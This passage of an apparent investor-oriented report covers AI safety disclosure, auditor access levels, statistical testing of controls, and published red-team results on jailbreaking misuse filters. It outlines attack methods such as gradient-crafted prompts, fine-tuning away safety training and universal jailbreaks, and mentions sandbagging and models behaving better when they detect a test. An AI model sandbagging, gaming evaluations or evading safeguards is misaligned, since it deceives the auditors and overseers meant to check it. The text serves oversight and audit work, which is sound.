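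A stock market listing closes one gap in state law. Since late 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Theft of a leading model's weights would very likely qualify, even if no one was hurt. But the company itself decides whether an incident is material. The rule also covers attacks on the company's own systems, so it might not apply when the company's model breaks into someone else's.

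### Penalties for false claims about AI

US authorities have so far mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors the app completed purchases with AI, when human workers completed nearly all of them by hand.

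A case about weapons scanners more closely resembles one about a false safeguard claim. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of overstating how well its AI scanners detected weapons in schools. According to the complaint, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed a classmate. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

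The stabbing exposed the scanner's failure. But if an AI developer's internal monitor misses a dangerous action, there may be no victim to complain, so regulators would probably depend on an employee coming forward. SB 53 protects some employees who do this, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks.

### What private investors can demand

Investors in a private company have the most leverage before they invest. A company raising money usually opens a data room, an online folder of confidential documents that serious investors can read after signing a non-disclosure agreement. The folder normally holds accounts, contracts and details of lawsuits. An investor can ask the developer to add security test results, incident records and outside evaluators' full reports.

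An investor can also ask for warranties, which are statements of fact in the purchase contract that entitle the investor to compensation if they are false. A developer might warrant that nobody outside an approved list had access to its weights in the past 12 months. The developer lists any exceptions in an attached schedule. That schedule is often more useful than the warranty, because to prepare it the developer's lawyers have to ask staff what went wrong.

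After the deal, information rights give larger investors regular reports. In standard American venture contracts, these rights cover accounts and budgets and let investors visit the company and question its officers. The company can usually refuse to reveal trade secrets, so an investor who wants safety reports should name them in the contract. A board seat gives much fuller access, but a director owes duties to the company and may not be free to pass on what they learn. Some investors instead accept a non-voting observer at board meetings.

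Investing billions of dollars doesn't guarantee any of these rights. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on its board, and it learned only shortly beforehand that the board would dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft then obtained an observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights, board seat or observer, according to court filings reported at the time.

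Calvello argues that investors in private AI companies generally lack even the thin protections that public shareholders have. This fits a pension fund that invests through a private equity firm and sees only what the firm chooses to share, but it is too strong for a fund that leads a round and can negotiate its own terms. Calvello suggests that investors who rely on a private equity firm ask it who outside the AI company can verify the controls, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a deployment.

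Private developers rarely publish their investment contracts, so it is unknown how often investors obtain such terms. No public record shows whether any investor in OpenAI has a warranty about its safeguards. Calvello writes that "almost no" private equity firm is being asked whether it looked at safety practices before investing, but cites no survey to support this.

### What shareholders in a listed company can demand

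When a company goes public, more people can see information about it, but its largest investors may see less than before, because the information rights in venture contracts usually end at listing. The SEC's Regulation FD also bars listed companies from giving important non-public information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. A fund that agrees generally can't trade the shares until the information becomes public or is no longer important.

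#### Inspecting the company's records

Anthropic is a Delaware company, and section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets any shareholder ask to inspect certain records for a proper purpose. If the purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, the shareholder needs some evidence, not just suspicion, that it may have happened.

Shareholders have used this right to investigate safety. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people in 2015, a shareholder obtained board minutes that showed no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court cited this in 2019 when it let a lawsuit against the directors go ahead. Boeing's shareholders obtained internal records after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, and their lawsuit ended in a $237.5 million settlement in 2021.

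Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. Shareholders can now usually get formal records, such as minutes and papers the board used for its decisions, but not employees' emails. These records would still be useful at Anthropic, where the minutes of the safety and risk committee should show how often it met and whether management told it about serious incidents, though they could not show whether a filter works.

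#### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders can also propose a shareholder vote on a request, such as publishing a report. Under SEC thresholds set in 2020, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares at the offering would have to wait until November 2027 to submit a proposal.

Proposals about AI have won substantial minorities:

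| Company and year | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 21% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 18% |
| Meta, 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 17% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on the sources of AI training data | About 36% |

The figure at Meta was low partly because Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes. Management opposed the proposal, so the 17% in favour amounted to more than two-fifths of everyone else's votes. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and could defeat any proposal on their own.

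None of the four proposals covered weight security or the monitoring of internal AI agents. Such proposals are usually advisory even when they pass, though a large minority vote in favor can still embarrass a board into publishing more. Companies have recently found it easier to keep proposals off the ballot. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that, for most of the proxy season's proposals through September 2026, they would no longer judge whether a company was entitled to exclude a proposal.

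#### Private engagement

A large shareholder, such as a fund that owns billions of dollars of stock, can usually get a meeting with a director and can vote against directors whose answers are poor. The threat of a vote is weaker at Anthropic, which warns that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

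Under Regulation FD, the best questions for investors to ask a listed company are ones it can answer publicly. For example, it is better to ask whether an outside tester has tried to get past the company's internal monitor this year, and whether the company will publish the result, than to ask for the result in private.

### What to ask for and what a refusal means

Developers normally keep a filter's weaknesses secret, and a listed company may be legally unable to answer one shareholder. A refusal is more informative when a private company is asking for money and can require confidentiality, but still won't let the investor's own expert see the record. Investors should also distinguish "we won't show you" from "we don't have it", because a missing record can be evidence that a control never operated.

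| Request | What a refusal would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Full version of a redacted risk report | The investor has to rely on the company's reasons for the redactions | That the hidden parts contain bad results; they may describe weapons or security weaknesses |
| Three months of weight-access logs, with approvals, for months the investor picks | There is no independent basis for believing that the two-person rule operated | That anyone broke the rule |
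| All safety incidents reported to the board or a state in the past year | The investor cannot tell how far public disclosures cover the known incidents | That there were serious unreported incidents |
| Outside testers' full reports, with the terms of their access | The investor cannot tell what the testers examined or whether they could report freely | That the testers found serious faults |
| Records of the last release that the company delayed over safety | There is no evidence that anyone has used the power to delay | That the power is empty; the company may be protecting product plans |
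| An estimate of what a 90-day delay would cost | The investor cannot judge how much financial pressure a pause would face | That management would ignore a safety warning |

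## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can see records that a developer would refuse to show a shareholder. The value of the auditor's conclusion depends heavily on which records they see. Two auditors could both report finding no serious problems, even though one spent four days typing questions into a chat window and the other spent four months with access to the company's logs and staff.

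### What each kind of access can show

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can get serious help from its models in making a dangerous pathogen. Seven kinds of access are relevant to this claim, and each supports a different conclusion.

With an ordinary account on the public product, the auditor can ask forbidden questions and count the refusals. One dangerous answer would disprove the claim. But a refusal reveals little about the model itself, since a filter may have blocked an answer the model could give. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that request limits can leave too few results to be statistically meaningful. The auditor also can't start testing until the model is on sale.

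Auditors can test what a model can do without its safeguards if the developer switches off the filters or supplies a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If skilled testers can't get useful help with a pathogen even from such a version, the developer's safety claim probably holds however badly the safeguards work. Otherwise, the claim depends entirely on the safeguards. Auditors also benefit from seeing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because this can show whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

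An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine the calculations behind its answers. These include the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which the auditor can use to work out how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. They also include activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs. An auditor allowed to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) can test whether a few examples restore an ability that safety training had suppressed.

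Training records cover the data a model learned from and the computing power used to train it. If the developer says it removed dangerous virology from the data, the auditor can search for any that remains. Computing records can also reveal models the developer did not disclose. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 AI chips for 90 days, and its declared projects account for 92% of that time. The remaining 8% is about 17 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations, or a third of the 10^26 at which California's law starts to apply. If the list of chips is complete, the auditor can conclude that any secret training run in that period used no more computing power than this.

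Internal documents include incident reports, risk assessments, meeting minutes and records of decisions. They can show whether the people who approved a launch had seen the pathogen test results, and whether anyone objected. They are weaker evidence of what the software does, because a document may describe how a filter was meant to work rather than how it does work.

Staff interviews help close that gap. An engineer may mention that the team switches the filter off when it slows down a test. The auditor shouldn't rely on such a remark alone, since staff can be mistaken or afraid to speak, but can use it to decide which logs to ask for next.

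The last kind of access is to systems used only inside the company. A developer has many models besides the one it advertises, including unfinished versions, research models, copies adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that is right about the best-known product but misses a riskier system elsewhere. An auditor could easily have missed the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's weapons filters did not run. To rule out such gaps, the auditor needs a full list of models and a way to check it, such as the computing records.

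### Why queries alone are too little

In a black-box test, the tester can only send requests to the model and read its answers. White-box access means full access to the model's internals, and grey-box access falls in between. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors more than black-box access, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside tests of the leading private models consisted almost entirely of queries. They added a fourth category, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built and tested the model.

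They mainly argue that a model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try. If an auditor sends *n* requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic and none produces a dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. (This is the rate *p* at which the chance of a clean result, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 0.05.) After 10,000 clean requests, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 300,000 failures a day for a product that handles a billion requests a day. Attackers raise the rate further because they search for the rare requests that produce dangerous answers.

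Queries also test the parts of a system together, so the tester can't tell whether the model or the filter refused. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box methods make the search for failures more efficient. An attacker with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a forbidden answer. The result is often a string of gibberish that no human tester would think of. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working them out on an openly available model and then trying them on the private ones. Other researchers almost entirely undid the safety training of large models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples.

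Internal access may also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which queries can almost never do. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A tester who compares answers to conservative and liberal users can only report finding no difference so far. Showing that the model's activations contain no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

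This last benefit is the least certain because, as Casper and colleagues concede, methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. A failure to find a trace may only mean that the tool was too weak. The case for letting auditors fine-tune a model or test versions without safeguards is stronger, because both rely on ordinary testing of a modified model. A developer can offer both through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

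Queries still have an advantage over documents, because they test the actual system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who has read all the policies but never tested the filter can't tell whether it works as intended.

Papers define the labels for auditor access differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, and Brundage and colleagues list it in one table as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues classify reading a model's chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. An investor therefore learns much more from a list of what the auditor was able to do than from the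 label "grey-box access".

### The developers' objection

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out its members' approach in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). The Forum accepts that outside assessors can find problems that internal teams miss, but it recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting secrets such as training data and model weights. It also recommends that assessors prove they can keep information safe before they receive any.

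How much access an assessor needs depends on the job. Repeating the company's own tests requires a nearly identical model and the exact original procedure, which the Forum says are often hard to provide. For designing new tests, the Forum suggests that a representative model and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful". Casper and colleagues ask for much more access than this.

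Giving auditors access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator could work out a model's size and some of its design from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Supervising visitors also takes up staff time.

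Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy. A developer could let them run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't release the weights. It could give them a mock model to practise on, then run their finished tests on the real one. Or it could bring them into a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, where the secrets are at least as sensitive. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since developers regularly hire researchers from their rivals.

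These answers don't fully solve the problem, because a skilled person could reconstruct parts of the weights from some outputs that look harmless. A developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that someone adjudicate such disputes. The security argument supports controlling how auditors see sensitive material, but it only weakly supports denying them access.

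Sources differ on who decides what access is necessary. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep they go. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes to an independent mediator, and under their proposal an auditor would count it against a company if it refused access without a good reason. Financial auditors already do something similar when a client withholds evidence, by qualifying their opinion or declining to give one. Investors should check whether an AI audit report mentions refused requests. If it mentions none, the company may have refused nothing, or the auditor may have asked for very little.

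### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell a quick check from a deep one. A level measures how confident the auditor is, not how good the safeguards are, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
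|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

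#### AAL-1

An AAL-1 audit covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, turn its filters on and off, and read its chain of thought. The company also provides a small number of internal documents, interviews with a few key people, and signed statements about matters the auditor can't check.

This access is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious conflicts between a company's policy and its paperwork. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

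In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so the audit can't rule out deliberate concealment. It can also miss model abilities that take great skill to draw out, models the company didn't mention, and rules that staff ignore in practice. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions wouldn't call such a short exercise an audit.

#### AAL-2

AAL-2 corresponds to what accountants call reasonable assurance. Auditors examine one or more systems and the company's wider practices, with grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, computing records and unredacted safety cases. They also interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams.

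The auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered directly. It repeats some of the company's own tests to see if it gets the same results, and compares release decisions with the written rules. It also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. These checks can reveal carelessness, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice.

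For an investor, AAL-2 differs greatly from AAL-1 because it is the lowest level at which an auditor tests operating effectiveness, for example by checking whether a release rule worked for a particular launch. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company isn't lying, so it could miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in places it didn't sample.

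#### AAL-3

At AAL-3, several audit firms work at the company for years, with white-box access to every model and authority to examine any system, process or decision. They see major training runs and launches as they happen, and they can read internal messages about safety. A certificate automatically becomes invalid when something important changes.

Auditors at AAL-3 should detect most concealment and any large undisclosed training run. They could still miss very elaborate deception, such as collusion among several parties or tampering with the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues think a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

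#### AAL-4

AAL-4 audits allow for the possibility that a company is deceiving its auditors. Several independently chosen teams inspect the company's sites without warning and interview its staff. They also take apart samples of its chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report stolen models or unexplained computing. These audits resemble arms control inspections, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that they might one day support a safety agreement between the United States and China. A company could still, in theory, escape detection by using an unforeseen trick or exploiting an unknown flaw in a well-tested code.

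#### Recommended levels and present limits

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the most advanced developers might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best available.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. One obstacle is that an auditor can study everything it receives and still not know what the company left out. Very small acts can matter a great deal, and they give the examples of switching off a safety feature and carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. A second obstacle is that such acts can happen at any moment, so the checking can never stop. The third is that the information auditors most need is often the most dangerous to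 share.

American regulators keep their own staff inside nuclear power stations and the largest banks. Embedding evaluators at AI developers in the same way could solve some of these access problems without complex technology.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet shown by experiment that an AAL-2 audit finds more faults than an AAL-1 audit of the same company. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are very uncertain. But even if AAL-2 cost ten times the estimate, money would hardly be the obstacle for a company with Anthropic's revenue. A shortage of qualified auditors and developers' reluctance to share secrets are more likely reasons for shallow audits.

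### What evaluators got in practice

Most outside work in 2025 fell short of even AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually had only black-box access and rarely had more than a few weeks before launch. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. They argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

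Evaluators also had practical problems that may not be apparent from their reports. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies sometimes changed a model halfway through a test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. Some set very low limits on requests. Companies often refused to rule out training on the evaluators' questions, which could make the same test unreliable for the next model.

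The deepest pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of by January 2026 gave auditors access to helpful-only models, chains of thought, some internal documents, one staff interview and private statements from the company. In one such statement, OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR had seen an unredacted version of a key document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

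Some auditors got better access during 2026, as METR did between Anthropic's February and August Risk Reports. Outside testers with deep access to OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents found gaps, and OpenAI then widened the system's coverage. But the developers gave this access voluntarily, and as of January, Brundage and colleagues had found no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

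### The UK institute's lost access

Even a well-established evaluator can lose access quickly. The UK AI Security Institute had usually tested leading models before their release, but on 9 September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

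Two weeks later, the problem also affected OpenAI. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

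These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation before publication. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request for the restriction, allowing developers to give the institute early access again.

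The episode shows that an investor can't assume the institute tested a new model just because it tested the last one. The change in October allowed developers to share their models with the institute but did not require them to. The episode is not evidence that the September models were unsafe, because a government's request would explain a missing test just as well as a company's wish to hide something. A system card should state which government body tested the model, and whether before or after release.

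### Who has to let auditors in

For now, American developers admit auditors mostly by choice. California's SB 53, for instance, does not require large developers to use any outside evaluators.

#### Illinois

Illinois will be the first state to require audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law sets rules on what auditors can access, how long records must be kept and what must be published, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

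There is much less agreement on what counts as a good audit. The Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, notes that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2023. Developers also write the safety frameworks that the Illinois law requires, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that framework.

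Other states are working on the missing standards. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia lawmakers have asked a commission to recommend how the state might license AI auditors, and Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if this goes as planned. Unlike the Illinois law, which requires developers to have an audit, these measures deal with who may carry it out.

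#### The European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company can sign it to help show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories agree to give outside evaluators adequate time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. That is about four times what the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got. The comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because a signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

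The Code is vaguer about the depth of access. It requires "appropriate" access and information, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each: black-box access with minimal information for best practice, grey-box access with substantial information for the state of the art, and white-box access with comprehensive information for more innovative methods. Under this scheme, a developer could meet the lowest standard by letting evaluators do little more than query the model. Charnock and colleagues think that might be suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, but that a big jump in ability calls for more. The scheme has no official status, so a developer and an evaluator could still disagree about what "appropriate" means.

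#### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed an audit requirement, but the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the audit proposal, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time OpenAI had backed such a federal requirement, though it supported only parts of the bill. Until Congress passes a final text, investors can't know which companies it would cover or what their auditors would see.

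#### The White House accord

Six companies accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

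The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to Stan, the companies only "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then.

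The words "auditor or evaluator" could cover anything from a year-long examination of the company to a few weeks of model testing. Neither Mascellino nor Stan reports any required level of access or assurance, and who pays the auditors is still unresolved. Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against. An auditor hired early could criticise the draft standards, but would then have to judge the company by rules the auditor had helped to shape.

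An AAL-2 audit takes months, so an auditor hired at the end of December is unlikely to finish one before spring 2027. Until then, an investor can ask each company which models the auditor's contract covers, whether the auditor can choose its own log samples, and whether it may examine systems that the public never uses.

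## Testing a safeguard and reading a certificate

An auditor with access to a developer's logs and staff still has to decide which records to check, how many, and what a clean result would mean. Accountants and security certifiers have long-established methods for making these decisions. The methods work better for a rule about who may copy model weights than for a misuse filter, because attackers look for requests that the auditor didn't try.

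### How an auditor tests a control

To test a claim that nobody gets access to a model's weights without a second employee's approval, an auditor usually starts with a walkthrough, following one real request from start to finish. An engineer shows how she asks for access, a colleague shows what he sees before he approves the request, and the auditor watches the entry appear in the log. One request is very weak evidence about all the others, but the auditor learns how the control should work and often where people can get around it. The engineer might mention that automated jobs read the weights through a shared account that needs no approval.

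The auditor then inspects the software's settings and the list of administrators, mainly to find out whether an engineer can approve her own request and whether an administrator can switch the check off without leaving a record.

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to confirm that the log is complete, for example by comparing it with the storage provider's own record of every access to the files. The auditor then picks entries at random and checks that each access was approved beforehand by a different person with the authority to approve it. Auditors call any case that departs from this rule an exception, even if the approval came only ten minutes late.

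Auditors can also carry out the control themselves, a procedure called reperformance. To test access controls on the model weights, the auditor could have an engineer request a dummy file without approval and see whether the system blocks the request. For a misuse filter, the auditor would send forbidden requests from an ordinary account instead of relying on the company's own test results.

A good report gives the number of exceptions, their cause and what the company did about them. Three missing approvals out of sixty might all come from a software fault that lasted one afternoon, or from a senior researcher who never asks for approval. The second cause is more worrying, and the auditor would probably want to check every access by that researcher. A second control, such as a cap on how fast data can leave the servers, sometimes limits the damage. The auditor can take this into account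 but should still report the exceptions.

The same steps work for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures agents, gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. In AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the auditor inspects the settings that limit the agent's tools and payment sizes, and reads the records of what the agent did. An independent tester also tries to make the agent exceed its limits.

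AIUC advises against relying on an agent's written reasoning, because it may not match the steps the model took. It prefers records of which tools the agent used, what permissions it had, and who approved its actions. The written reasoning may still help an auditor decide where to look.

### What a clean sample proves

The rough 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 3/*n*, works for any control that an auditor tests on *n* independent cases, not just for queries to a model. For small samples the exact bound is better. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

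*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The two are close for more than about 30 cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is an upper limit on the true rate, which may well be zero.

If an auditor randomly samples 60 accesses to a model's weights and finds that all were approved, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 4.9% of all accesses lacked approval. If staff opened the weights 2,000 times in the period, up to 97 of those accesses could have been unapproved. A company might accept that rate for expense claims, but a single unapproved access could be enough for someone to steal the weights. If one of the 60 sampled accesses had lacked approval, the upper bound would rise to about 7.7%.

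Random samples often miss rare failures. If 11 of those 2,000 accesses used an emergency override, a sample of 60 would miss all 11 about 72% of the time. But the auditor of a digital log rarely needs to sample, since a short program can check all 2,000 entries for a second approval. The auditor can then save the sample for questions that take human judgement, such as whether the engineer had a genuine reason to open the files.

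Misuse filters are harder to test because they face far more attempts. If a filter blocks all 300 attempts in a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. At a million attempts a month, 10,000 could succeed. Lowering the bound to one success a month would take about three million tests without a failure. A computer can send that many requests, but most would be slight variations on one another, so they would provide much less evidence than three million independent tests.

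### Attackers who adapt

The formula also assumes that the tested cases resemble the ones the control will handle later. This is roughly true of access approvals if staff don't know which ones the auditor will check. But an attacker whose request fails tries something different, and one who succeeds can repeat the method and share it. A filter that blocked every attempt in March might block very few in April if someone posted a working method online.

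For this reason, researchers often look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. The most useful result is then how many hours or how much money it takes to find one, rather than the share of requests the filter blocks.

The testers' effort is informative only if they have at least the advantages of real attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how to arrange this for novice attackers. The testers, called a red team, receive a set of harmful requests and may start with the easiest. They can use anything a novice could use, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They also know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will, so if the developer plans to publish a description of its filter, the red team should have it too.

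A red team with these advantages should overestimate how easily novices get past the safeguard, because real criminals can't choose the easiest requests from a set. The result doesn't extend to a foreign intelligence service, which has far more skill and patience.

### Published tests of misuse safeguards

Anthropic's researchers reported one of the largest such tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They recruited academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security testers. Participants earned a reward if they found one method that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The researchers chose questions whose answers would not be dangerous. To score an attempt, they had a model without safeguards answer the same questions, then used a language model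 to judge how much of the detail in those answers the participant had obtained.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours of effort (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The researchers based the estimate on usage logs and checked it against a survey of participants.

The bound applies to hours as well as to requests. With no success in 4,720 hours, the average effort needed could still be as low as about 1,600 hours (4,720 divided by 3). That is a lot for one person, but a thousand hobbyists spending two hours each over a weekend would exceed it. The calculation also wrongly treats all hours as equal.

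In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version of the filters to public testing for a week, after adjusting them to refuse fewer harmless requests. By its own account, four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filters and the questions had changed, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but an investor who had read only that result would probably have been too confident in the newer version.

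The definition of success also affects the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up, used eight questions and counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. A method that reliably reached 45% of that model's score would count as a failure, though a criminal might still find it useful. Before comparing two filters, a reader should check that the testers used the same cut-off for both.

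*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares safeguards across developers. Its testers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, so their counts are not comparable with Anthropic's. They searched both at random and with expert guidance, and found no universal jailbreaks in the most recent Claude and GPT models or in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the two models that were susceptible, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as the random search.

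That tenfold difference is a good reason to ask who carried out a test. If an auditor had run only the random search, the susceptible models would have looked much safer than they were. For the models where the testers found no jailbreak, they could give only a lower limit on the cost of finding one.

### Models that change after the test

The leaderboard also shows how quickly results can become outdated. Expert guidance produced universal jailbreaks for biology in xAI's Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In every other area, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and random search found more of them overall. Testing only biology would therefore have suggested that the safeguards had improved, while relying on the old results for other areas would have missed new weaknesses.

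An audit report should therefore name the exact version of everything the auditor tested, including the filter and its settings. AIUC lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, among them a different model version, new safety settings, extra tools and wider permissions. It generally favours retesting only the affected parts, as long as the company can show that the change didn't affect the rest. That is sensible for a new payment tool but harder to justify for a newly trained model, whose behaviour can change in ways nobody planned, as the Grok results suggest.

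### Models that recognise a test

Tests of a model's behaviour have a further weakness, because the model may be able to detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it does, the results will overstate how well it behaves in normal use. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training may have taught the model to be especially careful with anything that looks like a test question.

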